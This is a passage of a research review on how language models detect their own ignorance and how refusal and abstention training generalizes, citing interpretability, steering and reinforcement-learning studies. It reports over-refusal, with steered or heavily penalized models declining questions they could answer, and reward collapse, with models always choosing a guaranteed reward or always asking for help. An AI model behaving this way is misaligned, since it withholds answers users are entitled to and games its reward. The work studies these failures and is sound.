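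A general skill also requires the same signal to appear when the model has no record of a birthplace, when a question contains a false premise, and when the user leaves out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight. If each of these cases has its own signal, training on birthplaces won't affect the others, as the patchwork view predicts. Or the cases might share only the final step that produces the apology. Training that strengthened this step would make every kind of refusal more common, warranted or not, as the reluctance view predicts.

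### Features for familiar names

Some of the best evidence for a signal comes from sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or tone.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then looked for features that were active on most known entities and few unknown ones, or the reverse. They ranked each feature by its worst result across the four entity types, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low.

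In the model with 2 billion parameters, the top unknown-entity feature responded to Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. It also responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine". The top known-entity feature responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine".

The features came from the base model, before Google trained it as a chat assistant, yet they affected refusals in the chat version. When the researchers added the unknown-entity feature to the smaller chat model's activations, the model refused almost every question about unknown entities of all four types, and even refused a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it refuse much less often. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. Chat training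 had apparently connected refusal to a distinction the base model already made across several subjects, much as the linking idea predicts.

Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. A model retrieves stored facts about a name using attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. The unknown-entity feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, so the model retrieved less about it.

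In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a related mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and topics switch them off. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answered "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it responded that it could find no definitive record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

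This mechanism can fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Its "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and this switched off the default refusal even though the model couldn't recall a paper by him. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The account is also incomplete. The researchers usually had to change the features far more than they vary naturally, and activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

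Whether a model recognizes a name therefore only roughly predicts whether it will answer correctly. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that predicted errors on questions the chat model had chosen to answer. The best one in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma was active on text such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it seems to represent missing information in general. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, so a developer who relied on it would still have to accept many mistakes.

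Not all models decline by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions. Of these, 296 were about facts from before the end of its training data, including obscure ones such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards. The model got 156 of the 296 wrong and declined none. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions name a year. In this model, answering is the default, and a cue about dates seems to trigger refusal. On questions about later events, its activations separated refusals from wrong answers nearly 10 percentage points better than the questions' wording did. So the model was responding to more than the year, but whatever it was responding to didn't make it decline obscure questions about the past.

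### Confident errors about familiar people

Haiku's mistake about Karpathy belongs to a class of errors that Cheang and colleagues studied systematically. They had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 unfinished sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, then divided its wrong answers into two kinds.

Some wrong answers are little more than guesses. A model with nothing stored about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", which has no particular connection to the name. Other wrong answers come from a strong but false association, such as linking Barack Obama's birth to Chicago because the training text often mentions Obama and the city together.

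To sort the errors, the researchers measured how much each answer depended on the person's name:

1. Record the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible next words.
2. Block attention from the name, so that the model can't use what it has stored about that person, and record the probabilities again.
3. Measure how much the two sets of probabilities differ.
4. Call the error a false association if the difference is larger than the average for correct answers, and a guess if it isn't.

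This gave 3,506 correct answers, 7,381 guesses and 1,406 false associations. The dividing line is somewhat arbitrary, since some correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers.

Inside the model, false associations looked much like correct answers. Cheang and colleagues compared activations at the last position before the answer, in one of the later layers. The activations for guesses resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 (1 means two sets of activations point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated). The activations for correct answers and for false associations varied much more, with an average similarity of about 0.2, because the model had brought in information specific to each person. The model brings in little of this information when it guesses, so the activations mostly reflect the form of the question.

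The researchers next trained probes to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error, and tested two simpler measures that don't use activations. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers vs guesses | Correct answers vs false associations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention paid to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
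| Activations at the last position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The model's probability for its own answer doesn't separate false associations from correct answers, because it is as high for one as for the other. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree works only slightly better (0.62, compared with 0.84 for guesses). The best probe finds some signal, but with an ordinary cutoff it would catch 60% of the false associations and also reject 32% of the correct answers. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern, with activations at the last position giving an AUROC of 0.92 for guesses and 0.63 for false associations.

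This result is partly due to how the errors were sorted. An error counts as a false association only if it depends on the person's name at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so a probe that reads attention to the name was bound to struggle with these errors. This is less of a problem for the answer's probability, which wasn't used directly in the sorting. The researchers also altered activations at the name and at the last position, and both mattered as much for false associations as for correct answers.

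Cheang and colleagues conclude that these signals show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. This fits the mistake about Karpathy. It also limits how much an internal estimate can help a model abstain, because a model that confidently recalls a falsehood may have little internal sign of the error.

False associations are also more common for famous people. For questions about the least popular people in the study, 94% of answers were guesses and 1% were false associations. For the most popular, 52% were correct, 34% were guesses and 14% were false associations, so nearly three in ten errors were the kind that is hard to detect. A developer who collects training questions about obscure people will therefore see very few of these errors, even though users who ask about famous people will see many.

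### What refusal training picked up

Cheang and colleagues then tested whether training a model to decline one kind of error makes it decline the other. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 questions where it had guessed, paired with refusals, and 1,000 it had answered correctly, paired with the unchanged answers. They tested it on 200 new questions of each kind.

The trained model declined 82% of the questions where it had guessed, 28% of those where it had made a false association, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. With 29.5% as the false-abstention rate, discrimination (d′) is about 1.45 for guesses and about −0.04, effectively zero, for false associations.

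The model declined false associations about as often as it declined facts it had right, and random refusals at the same rate would have worked equally well. The 28% result is therefore not a weaker version of the 82% result.

The result for guesses partly supports a general skill. After training on only 2,000 examples, the model applied what it had learned to people who weren't in the training data. But the new questions covered the same four types of fact as the training, so the experiment doesn't show that the habit would extend to films or medicine. The result for false associations fits neither a universal sense of ignorance nor a list of memorized topics, because the model's refusals depended on how it had produced the original error, even though the types of fact were the same in both cases.

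Training on false associations worked badly even for new false associations, of which the model declined only 33%. It declined 23.5% of the guesses. Cheang and colleagues argue that false associations have no common pattern for the model to learn, because the activations for each one mostly reflect the person involved.

Fine-tuning also seems to have used only part of the signal for guesses. If the evidence varies equally for both kinds of question, the best probe's AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the trained model. A better training method might close some of that gap. There is much less to gain for false associations, where the best probe's AUROC corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7.

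These limits might not be fixed, because training could also strengthen a signal. Kazei trained probes to predict whether small models would answer correctly, and counted only the accuracy that the question's wording couldn't explain. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, this was about 25 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for Qwen3-4B. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model. Kazei also moved the probes between three sets of questions without retraining them. Llama's probe kept about four fifths of its advantage over always predicting the more common outcome, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma lost most of theirs.

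Kazei points to refusal training as a possible cause. Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they had answered confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. However, Google's Gemma 2 report, as quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, says that data encouraging refusals improved factual accuracy, so Gemma had at least some related training. The models also differ in their training text and in many other ways. A much better test would compare copies of one base model trained with and without such refusals.

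### Do different kinds of abstention share a direction?

The signals discussed so far all concern missing or false facts. Three papers from 2026 examine whether models represent other reasons for declining in the same way. The basic method is to average a model's activations over requests it should decline, do the same for requests it should answer, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and researchers can compare the directions for different kinds of abstention.

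Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals due to ignorance with refusals for safety. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unverifiable, another asks for something harmful or private, and the other two are harmless, answerable versions of these. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with copies they had trained further in both kinds of refusal.

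Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added ambiguous questions. Their paired prompts differ in only one or two phrases. For ambiguity, they removed "2006" from a question about the release date of the film *Casino Royale*, because more than one film has that name. For knowledge, they replaced *Pride and Prejudice* with an invented novel in a question about its author. For safety, they replaced a request about picking a lock with one about planning meals. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B.

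*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. The table shows how similar the directions for these kinds of refusal were.

| Study | Kinds of abstention compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
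| Son and colleagues | Knowledge and safety | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Joad and colleagues | Eleven kinds, in pairs | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Itai and colleagues | Knowledge and safety | 0.19 |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguity and knowledge | 0.16 |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguity and safety | 0.09 |

The two figures for knowledge and safety differ so much that the choice of method must matter a great deal. Son and colleagues measured similarity at the layer where it was highest, while Itai and colleagues measured it between the layers where each direction most affected the model's behaviour. Son and colleagues also kept only prompts that all six models correctly refused or correctly answered. Their knowledge and safety directions may therefore both partly represent a decision to refuse. Even the lowest figure in the table is above what unrelated directions would give (within about 0.02 of zero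 in Qwen3-4B), so there is probably some overlap, but a similarity of 0.09 is very low.

Ambiguity seems to be the hardest kind of not knowing to detect. In Qwen3-4B's middle layers, prompts about fictional things separated clearly from prompts about real ones, and harmful requests from harmless ones, but ambiguous questions did not separate from clear ones in this way. If the signal for ambiguity is faint, training a model on forgotten facts may do little to help it notice ambiguous questions.

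Son and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one kind of refusal works on the other. A probe trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones separated unanswerable knowledge questions from answerable ones with 0.80 to 0.86 accuracy. In the opposite direction, accuracy was only 0.58 to 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. They suggest that a component shared by both kinds of refusal first determines that the model will refuse, and its last few layers then determine the reason. In their account, safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals rely more on features specific to them.

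That would disappoint a developer who hopes that training on ignorance will spread to other grounds for declining. But the measure doesn't rule out another explanation, that the knowledge probe might rank the safety prompts quite well with its cutoff in the wrong place, as happened with Kadavath and colleagues' confidence scores on new tasks. An AUROC for each transfer would help separate these possibilities.

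### Why a shared direction doesn't show that behaviour transfers

Even if two kinds of abstention share a direction, training on one may not improve the other. In Son and colleagues' results, a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only slightly better than guessing on safety refusals, in the same models where the two directions had a similarity of at least 0.70. A direction describes the difference between two averages, and two such differences can be similar even when quite different tests are needed to tell the individual cases apart.

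A shared direction may also represent the act of declining to answer, which separate mechanisms for detecting different kinds of ignorance could each trigger. If so, improving one of those mechanisms would not help the model detect other kinds of ignorance, and making the model more ready to decline would make it wrongly decline more questions of every kind.

Kazei's steering experiments on Qwen3-1.7B show what an internal signal for not knowing might look like. The model's refusal direction controlled how a response began, but had little to do with whether the model knew the fact. Kazei pushed the model's activations along this direction while it answered 30 questions that it normally got wrong. With a moderate push, 97% of its responses opened with words typical of its refusals, such as "As of", but only 30% were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Making the model begin with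 those words, without changing its activations, produced refusals about as often. Pushing the other way turned most of its refusals into wrong answers and left nearly all of its correct answers intact.

Joad and colleagues found that very different directions had almost the same effect on whether a model refused. Strengthening any of the eleven made the model refuse more prompts, both those it should refuse and those it should answer. On a test designed so that the unsteered models were right half of the time, the steered models' accuracy stayed between 47% and 54%. With the direction for incomplete requests, for example, Gemma refused 92% of the prompts it should have refused and 94% of those it should have answered. These figures come from strong steering, which makes it hard for any direction to look selective, but both refusal rates also rose together as the researchers increased the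 strength. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced, such as moral objections or short expressions of confusion.

When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable and impossible requests. So the different kinds of refusal don't all depend on one component, even though adding any one direction can produce refusals of every kind.

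Itai and colleagues also found that changing the direction for one kind of abstention could affect the others. Subtracting the safety direction from Qwen3-4B made it invent an actress for a nonexistent film character, although it had previously expressed uncertainty about who the character was. Changing the knowledge or safety direction affected all three kinds of abstention, while changing the ambiguity direction affected knowledge questions but not safety ones. Adding a direction could make the model decline questions it should have answered. They derived and tested the directions on prompts built in the same way, so it isn't clear how far these effects extend beyond such prompts.

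In all of these steering experiments, researchers changed activations directly, whereas developers change models through training. Son and colleagues did train models on both knowledge refusals and safety refusals, one after the other. Both orders produced high rates of safety refusal, but training on safety refusals first substantially reduced the models' general abilities and their correct answers, which the other order preserved. They suspect that safety training followed by knowledge training suppresses responses broadly. The two kinds of refusal might interact this way if they shared a way of declining but not a way of recognizing when to decline.

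## Does rewarding abstention generalize better than showing examples?

When Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on refusals, the model used only part of the signal that a probe could read from its activations. Reinforcement learning might use more of it, because the model tries both answering and abstaining and learns from the reward for each, instead of copying labels a developer fixed in advance.

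Few studies directly compare rewarding abstention with showing examples. Those that do suggest that reinforcement learning mostly helps models answer more questions correctly. The evidence is mixed on whether it makes them better at recognizing what they don't know or makes their caution generalize further.

### The arithmetic of guessing

The scoring rule in *Honesty over Accuracy* deducts λ points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right, p, is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Without a penalty, guessing always raises the expected score. With one, a model should answer as long as the penalty is below p/(1 − p), which is 4 for a model that is right 80% of the time.

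Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument for language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025). Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trace the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input.

Suppose that λ is 3 and the model writes eight responses to one question: two abstentions, four right answers and two wrong ones. GRPO, a common training method, compares each response's reward with the group's average, which here is −0.25. The abstentions score 0.25 above the average, so training makes them more probable. The six answers score slightly below it on average, because only 67% were right and answering needs 75% accuracy to score as well as abstaining. If all eight responses had been answers, training would have had no abstention to make more probable, however large the penalty.

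The arithmetic treats each question separately, but training changes parameters that all questions share. A model could therefore learn to abstain on the questions it would get wrong, or just to abstain more often overall.

### Penalties below and above the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether the rule predicts what a trained model does. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on GSM8K's school maths problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 70.1% of the training problems correctly, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained copies of the model for 100 steps with different penalties and tested them on 500 held-out problems. The original model abstained on 2% of the held-out problems.

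| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering pays | Abstentions on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of the threshold) | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 (0.8 times the threshold) | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times the threshold) | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 (four times the threshold) | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

With a penalty of 2.93, the model started below the required 75% accuracy but kept answering. Its accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, after which answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between the model improving and ceasing to answer. With the largest penalty, accuracy reached only 77% and 80% in the two runs, short of the required 90%, and the model stopped answering. Skipping hard problems doesn't fully explain the rise in accuracy, because accuracy also rose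 to 79% with the smallest penalty, when the model hardly abstained.

A more direct test of this explanation used logic puzzles in which the model could make an unchecked claim for a guaranteed reward, or earn a different reward for an answer that a program verified. Control runs gave the second reward at random, at the model's starting success rate, so improving did not increase the reward. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine control runs collapsed to choosing the guaranteed reward, while five of the nine other runs did not.

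The abstentions on GSM8K were only partly selective. With a penalty of 2.93, the model abstained on 11% of the held-out problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest. But with the largest penalty, it abstained even on problems it had solved all eight times, although answering those would have earned more reward. With penalties below the threshold, it answered most of the problems where its chance of being right was too low to justify answering. Whether it abstained depended much more on its average accuracy than on its chance of solving each problem.

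A shared bias might explain why the model gave up on problems it could always solve. In the logic puzzles, before reinforcement learning, an update computed on one puzzle moved the model's verdict on the others almost equally, as if training were shifting a single bias. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't measure this for abstention.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining instead of the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average by answering. Granite-3.3-2B got 46.8% of a set of multiple-choice medical questions right, so it should favour abstaining when the reward for abstaining is above about −0.06. Qwen-3-4B got 67.5% right, so its threshold is 0.35.

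The results roughly fit these predictions. Granite abstained 7% of the time when abstaining earned −0.25, 78% when it earned 0 and 100% when it earned 0.3. Qwen abstained 6.5%, 16% and 41% of the time at the same three rewards. At the highest reward, Qwen got 82% of the questions it answered right, so its abstentions were well chosen. However, the test had only about 100 questions.

On open-ended maths problems, Granite never abstained after reinforcement learning alone. It had said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its responses beforehand, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it first on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. The version without the examples got 66% right and 34% wrong. If it had abstained on a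 random 39% of the problems, it would have got about 40% right and 21% wrong, which is better than the fine-tuned version on both counts. The examples gave reinforcement learning some abstentions to reinforce, but they also seem to have made the model worse at maths.

### Maths problems made unsolvable

Reinforcement learning for maths usually doesn't reward abstaining. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that this training could reduce a model's refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the problems before training and 8% after. Kirichenko and colleagues found a related weakness in reasoning models.

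To reverse this, Song and colleagues created SUM, a set of unsolvable maths problems. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, alter competition problems by deleting key information, making it vague, adding impossible conditions, referring to something the problem doesn't mention, or removing the question. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the solver must find it from the average of the rest. The altered version doesn't say where the list starts. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained with SUM worked out that the starting number and the length of the list were both unknown, and said it didn't know.

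Two of the researchers checked a random sample of o3-mini's alterations and judged that 87% had worked, so about one in eight of the "unanswerable" problems was mislabelled.

The reward was 1 for solving a solvable problem or refusing an unsolvable one, and 0 for everything else, including wrong answers. If a model estimates that a problem has probability u of being unsolvable, refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p, where p is its chance of success if a solution exists. Refusing therefore earns more when u is greater than p/(1 + p). That threshold is about 47% for a problem the model would solve 90% of the time, but only about 5% for one it would solve 5% of the time. The reward was meant to teach models to spot missing information, but it also gives them some incentive to refuse problems that are merely hard.

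Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems. Each cell in the table gives the result of ordinary reinforcement learning, then the result with SUM.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM problems refused | 2% → 90% | 1% → 73% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 1% |
| UMWP problems refused | 8% → 85% | 1% → 81% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
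| SelfAware questions refused | 9% → 99% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| GSM8K problems solved | 90% → 85% | 90% → 88% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| MATH-500 problems solved | 72% → 72% | 70% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 70% → 70% |
| AMC 2023 problems solved | 57% → 50% | 55% → 47% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

Within maths, this is good evidence that the models learned to refuse selectively. Three of the four refused most of the unsolvable problems and still solved nearly as many ordinary ones. The losses were largest on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems.

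SelfAware differs much more from the training data, since it asks factual questions that nobody can settle, such as where all aliens live. Song and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But their tests, like the R-Tuning tests, left out SelfAware's answerable questions, so the refusals could equally reflect a general reluctance to answer. Oddly, three of the four models refused more often on SelfAware than on SUM, the kind of problem they had trained on. SelfAware's questions may be easy to recognize as unanswerable. In *Abstain-R1*, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 82% of them before any abstention training.

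### Rewards for saying what is missing

*Abstain-R1* adds a reward for explaining why a question has no answer. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 4,600 worked examples, which a larger model wrote for questions from parts of AbstentionBench. Reinforcement learning on SUM follows, with about 30% of the problems unanswerable. On the unanswerable problems, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if a second model judges that the response correctly identifies what is missing. On answerable problems, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" loses 1.

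*Abstain-R1* trains a model to recognize flawed questions but gives it no incentive to admit gaps in its own knowledge. When a solution exists but the model can't find it, the model earns less reward for admitting this than for inventing an answer.

The paper compares several ways of training the same 3-billion-parameter model, so it is one of the few direct tests of rewards against examples. The test covers subjects such as medicine, ethics and reading comprehension as well as maths. The last column gives d′, calculated from the two refusal rates.

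| Training | Unanswerable: refuses | Unanswerable: refuses and says what is missing | Answerable: refuses | Answerable: correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 1% | 19% | 49% | −0.4 |
| None, but five examples in the prompt | 59% | 44% | 23% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Examples only | 52% | 37% | 17% | 55% | 1.0 |
| Examples only, with SUM examples added | 78% | 64% | 24% | 47% | 1.5 |
| Rewards only | 65% | 9% | 13% | 53% | 1.5 |
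| Examples, then rewards | 68% | 55% | 20% | 57% | 1.3 |

The best evidence that rewards generalize well comes from the version trained with rewards alone. It was trained only on maths, yet it separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than the version trained on the first set of examples, even though those examples came from the same sources as most of the test. However, it could rarely say what was missing, a skill that came mostly from the examples.

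But the version trained on more examples did just as well on d′. It had seen worked solutions to the same maths problems that the reinforcement learning used, and it trained for as many steps. It was less accurate, getting 47% of the answerable questions right, compared with 57% for the full method. So with similar training problems, examples taught the model to spot unanswerable questions about as well as rewards did. These d′ figures are rough because they pool many datasets, and a model could raise its score by refusing more often on the datasets where unanswerable questions are common.

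*Abstain-R1* also varies the penalty for wrongly saying "I don't know". Without the penalty, the model refused 82% of unanswerable questions and 36% of answerable ones. With it, the model refused 68% and 20%. The penalty made the model refuse less often but didn't change how well it distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones (d′ is 1.3 in both cases).

The full method transferred less well to Abstain-QA, a benchmark that neither stage of training had used. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 40%, and false refusals from 15% to 17%. That raised d′ from 0.5 to 0.7, a small gain. *Abstain-R1* gives no results on this benchmark for the versions trained only on examples or only on rewards, so it can't show which method transfers better.

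### Following a stated threshold

A model that had learned the reward arithmetic as a general rule would adjust when a user stated how sure it must be. Terven and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B. Their prompts stated a confidence threshold τ, and the reward was 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the probability of being right was greater than τ. They trained the model on trivia with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85.

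They compared the trained models with a calibrated confidence filter, which needs much less compute. The original model writes an answer and then judges whether it is true. A formula fitted on 500 other questions turns that judgement into a probability, and the system releases the answer only if the probability is above τ. The table shows averages over the two test thresholds, using the best of four reinforcement learning recipes.

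| Method | TriviaQA: score | TriviaQA: answered / share wrong | NQ-Open: score | NQ-Open: answered / share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79% / 43% | −0.279 | 57% / 74% |
| Best reinforcement learning recipe | +0.009 | 28% / 22% | −0.023 | 10% / 49% |
| Calibrated filter | +0.024 | 20% / 23% | −0.031 | 11% / 64% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

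Reinforcement learning did much better than the prompt alone but did not beat the filter on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, whose questions come from a different source, it scored slightly higher than the filter, although both did worse than never answering. The paper gives no margin of error for this comparison, and the results varied a lot between training runs.

The trained model also barely responded to the threshold in the prompt. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of trivia questions the model answered fell by only 2 percentage points. That share fell by about as much in a control whose reward always used 0.75, regardless of the threshold in the prompt. The trained model had become more cautious, but it hadn't learned to adjust its caution to the requested threshold.

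Terven and colleagues point out one possible reason. When all eight responses to a question are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount. Training compares the rewards with each other, so this reduction has no effect. The model can learn about the threshold only from questions that it sometimes answers and sometimes declines. Each run also used only 504 questions, so a longer run might do better.

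### Charging for searches

Developers can also train abstention indirectly. In *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) let a 3-billion-parameter model search Wikipedia while answering questions, and reduced its reward for a right answer when it searched more than it needed to. Under this reward, the best policy is to search only when the model doesn't know the answer. At test time, they removed the search tool and treated any attempt to search as "I don't know". Their method, MASH, needs no labels for what the model knows.

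They compared it with preference training. For questions the model could answer, the preferred response was the right answer and the rejected one was an abstention. For questions it couldn't answer, they swapped the two. They trained both models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and tested them on two sets of simpler questions. Each cell gives the abstention rate on questions the original model always got wrong, followed by the rate on questions it always got right.

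| Test set | MASH | d′ | Preference training | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (trained) | 91% / 31% | 1.9 | 86% / 12% | 2.2 |
| Natural Questions | 80% / 28% | 1.4 | 77% / 9% | 2.1 |
| TriviaQA | 78% / 26% | 1.4 | 72% / 5% | 2.2 |

The model that learned from fixed examples transferred better here. It told the two kinds of question apart almost as well on the new datasets as before, while MASH lost about a quarter of its d′. This counts against the idea that rewards always generalize further, though both new datasets still contain short factual questions. MASH has a practical advantage, because restoring its search tool lets it answer questions instead of abstaining. On Natural Questions, it answered 51% correctly with search, compared with 24% for the preference-trained model, which can't search.

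Gul and colleagues also tried replacing the search engine with a helper that always gave the right answer. In every run, the model learned to ask for help on every question. They regard this setup as equivalent to rewarding abstention directly, and conclude that direct training would fail too.

That conclusion is too strong. Under one of their reward schemes, asking for help on Natural Questions always earned at least 0.5 points, while a model trained to answer without help was right only 26% of the time. The threshold rule predicts a collapse when the reward for the safe option is so high. Bottman and Oblomkov's model, which earned less for the safe option relative to its accuracy, kept answering.

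### Better abstention or better answers?

A model that makes fewer mistakes after training may have learned when to abstain, or it may simply know more of the answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two effects with a formula:

error rate = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions, and c is the share of questions the trained model answers. A is the share of those answered questions that training changed from wrong to right, minus the share it changed from right to wrong. D is the share of the trained model's abstentions that were on questions the original model got wrong.

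Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 50 questions, including 35 of those 40. If its other answers stay the same, it makes 5 errors in 50 answers, an error rate of 10%. If training also corrects 3 of those 5 errors, the rate falls to 4%, but this further drop does not come from abstention.

They applied the formula to TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On average over three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions fell on questions the original model got wrong. They then had the original model answer each question several times and added a filter that withheld its answer where the samples varied most in meaning. The figure was 84.6% when the filter withheld as many answers as TruthRL did. TruthRL's advantage over the filtered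 model came entirely from answering questions more accurately.

So they trained models only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining, and then added a filter based on a probe. The table gives the average error rate among answered questions. Within each row, all three systems answered the same number of questions.

| Abstention training method | Error rate with that method | Filter on the untrained model | Filter on a model trained for accuracy |
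|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (examples) | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (rewards) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO (rewards) | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Rewarding abstention gave mixed results. TruthRL did better than a filter on an untrained model, but UCPO, which adjusts its abstention reward during training, did worse. R-Tuning, which trains on examples, also did worse than the filter. None of the three did better on average than accuracy training with a filter, although TruthRL came close and had the lower error rate in 10 of 27 comparisons.

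A filter's threshold is also easy to change, whereas changing the reward did not give fine control over how often the model answered in either of two studies. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three rewards for abstaining, from −0.5 to 0.5, and the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. Bottman and Oblomkov's penalties had a much larger effect, but mainly by making the model stop answering altogether.

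Training for accuracy often made the model's ordinary confidence signals less reliable, which weakens the filter. The probe stayed more reliable because the researchers refitted it after training. A developer who kept an old filter on a newly trained model might not get the same results.

### What the reward leaves to the training cases

A reward for abstaining has no effect unless the training includes cases where the model can earn it. When *Abstain-R1* leaves unanswerable problems out of training, the model refuses only 4% of the unanswerable questions in the test. It also gets 67.5% of the answerable ones right, 10 points more than with the full method, so the full method's added caution considerably reduces accuracy on answerable questions.

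The share of unanswerable problems in the training data also matters. Song and colleagues found that a share of 1% hardly changed the models' behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B reached a refusal rate of about 80% with a 10% share, while the smaller maths model needed 30%. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. This is a serious loss, but much smaller than the total collapse Zhou and colleagues saw on TimeQA with the same proportion.

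The training cases also determine what kind of ignorance the model practises admitting. Every GSM8K problem has an answer, so Bottman and Oblomkov's model could learn about its own mistakes but not about missing information. Training on SUM has roughly the opposite limit. A model that learned SUM's reward perfectly, and could always tell whether a problem was solvable, would refuse every flawed problem but still guess at every solvable one that was too hard for it.

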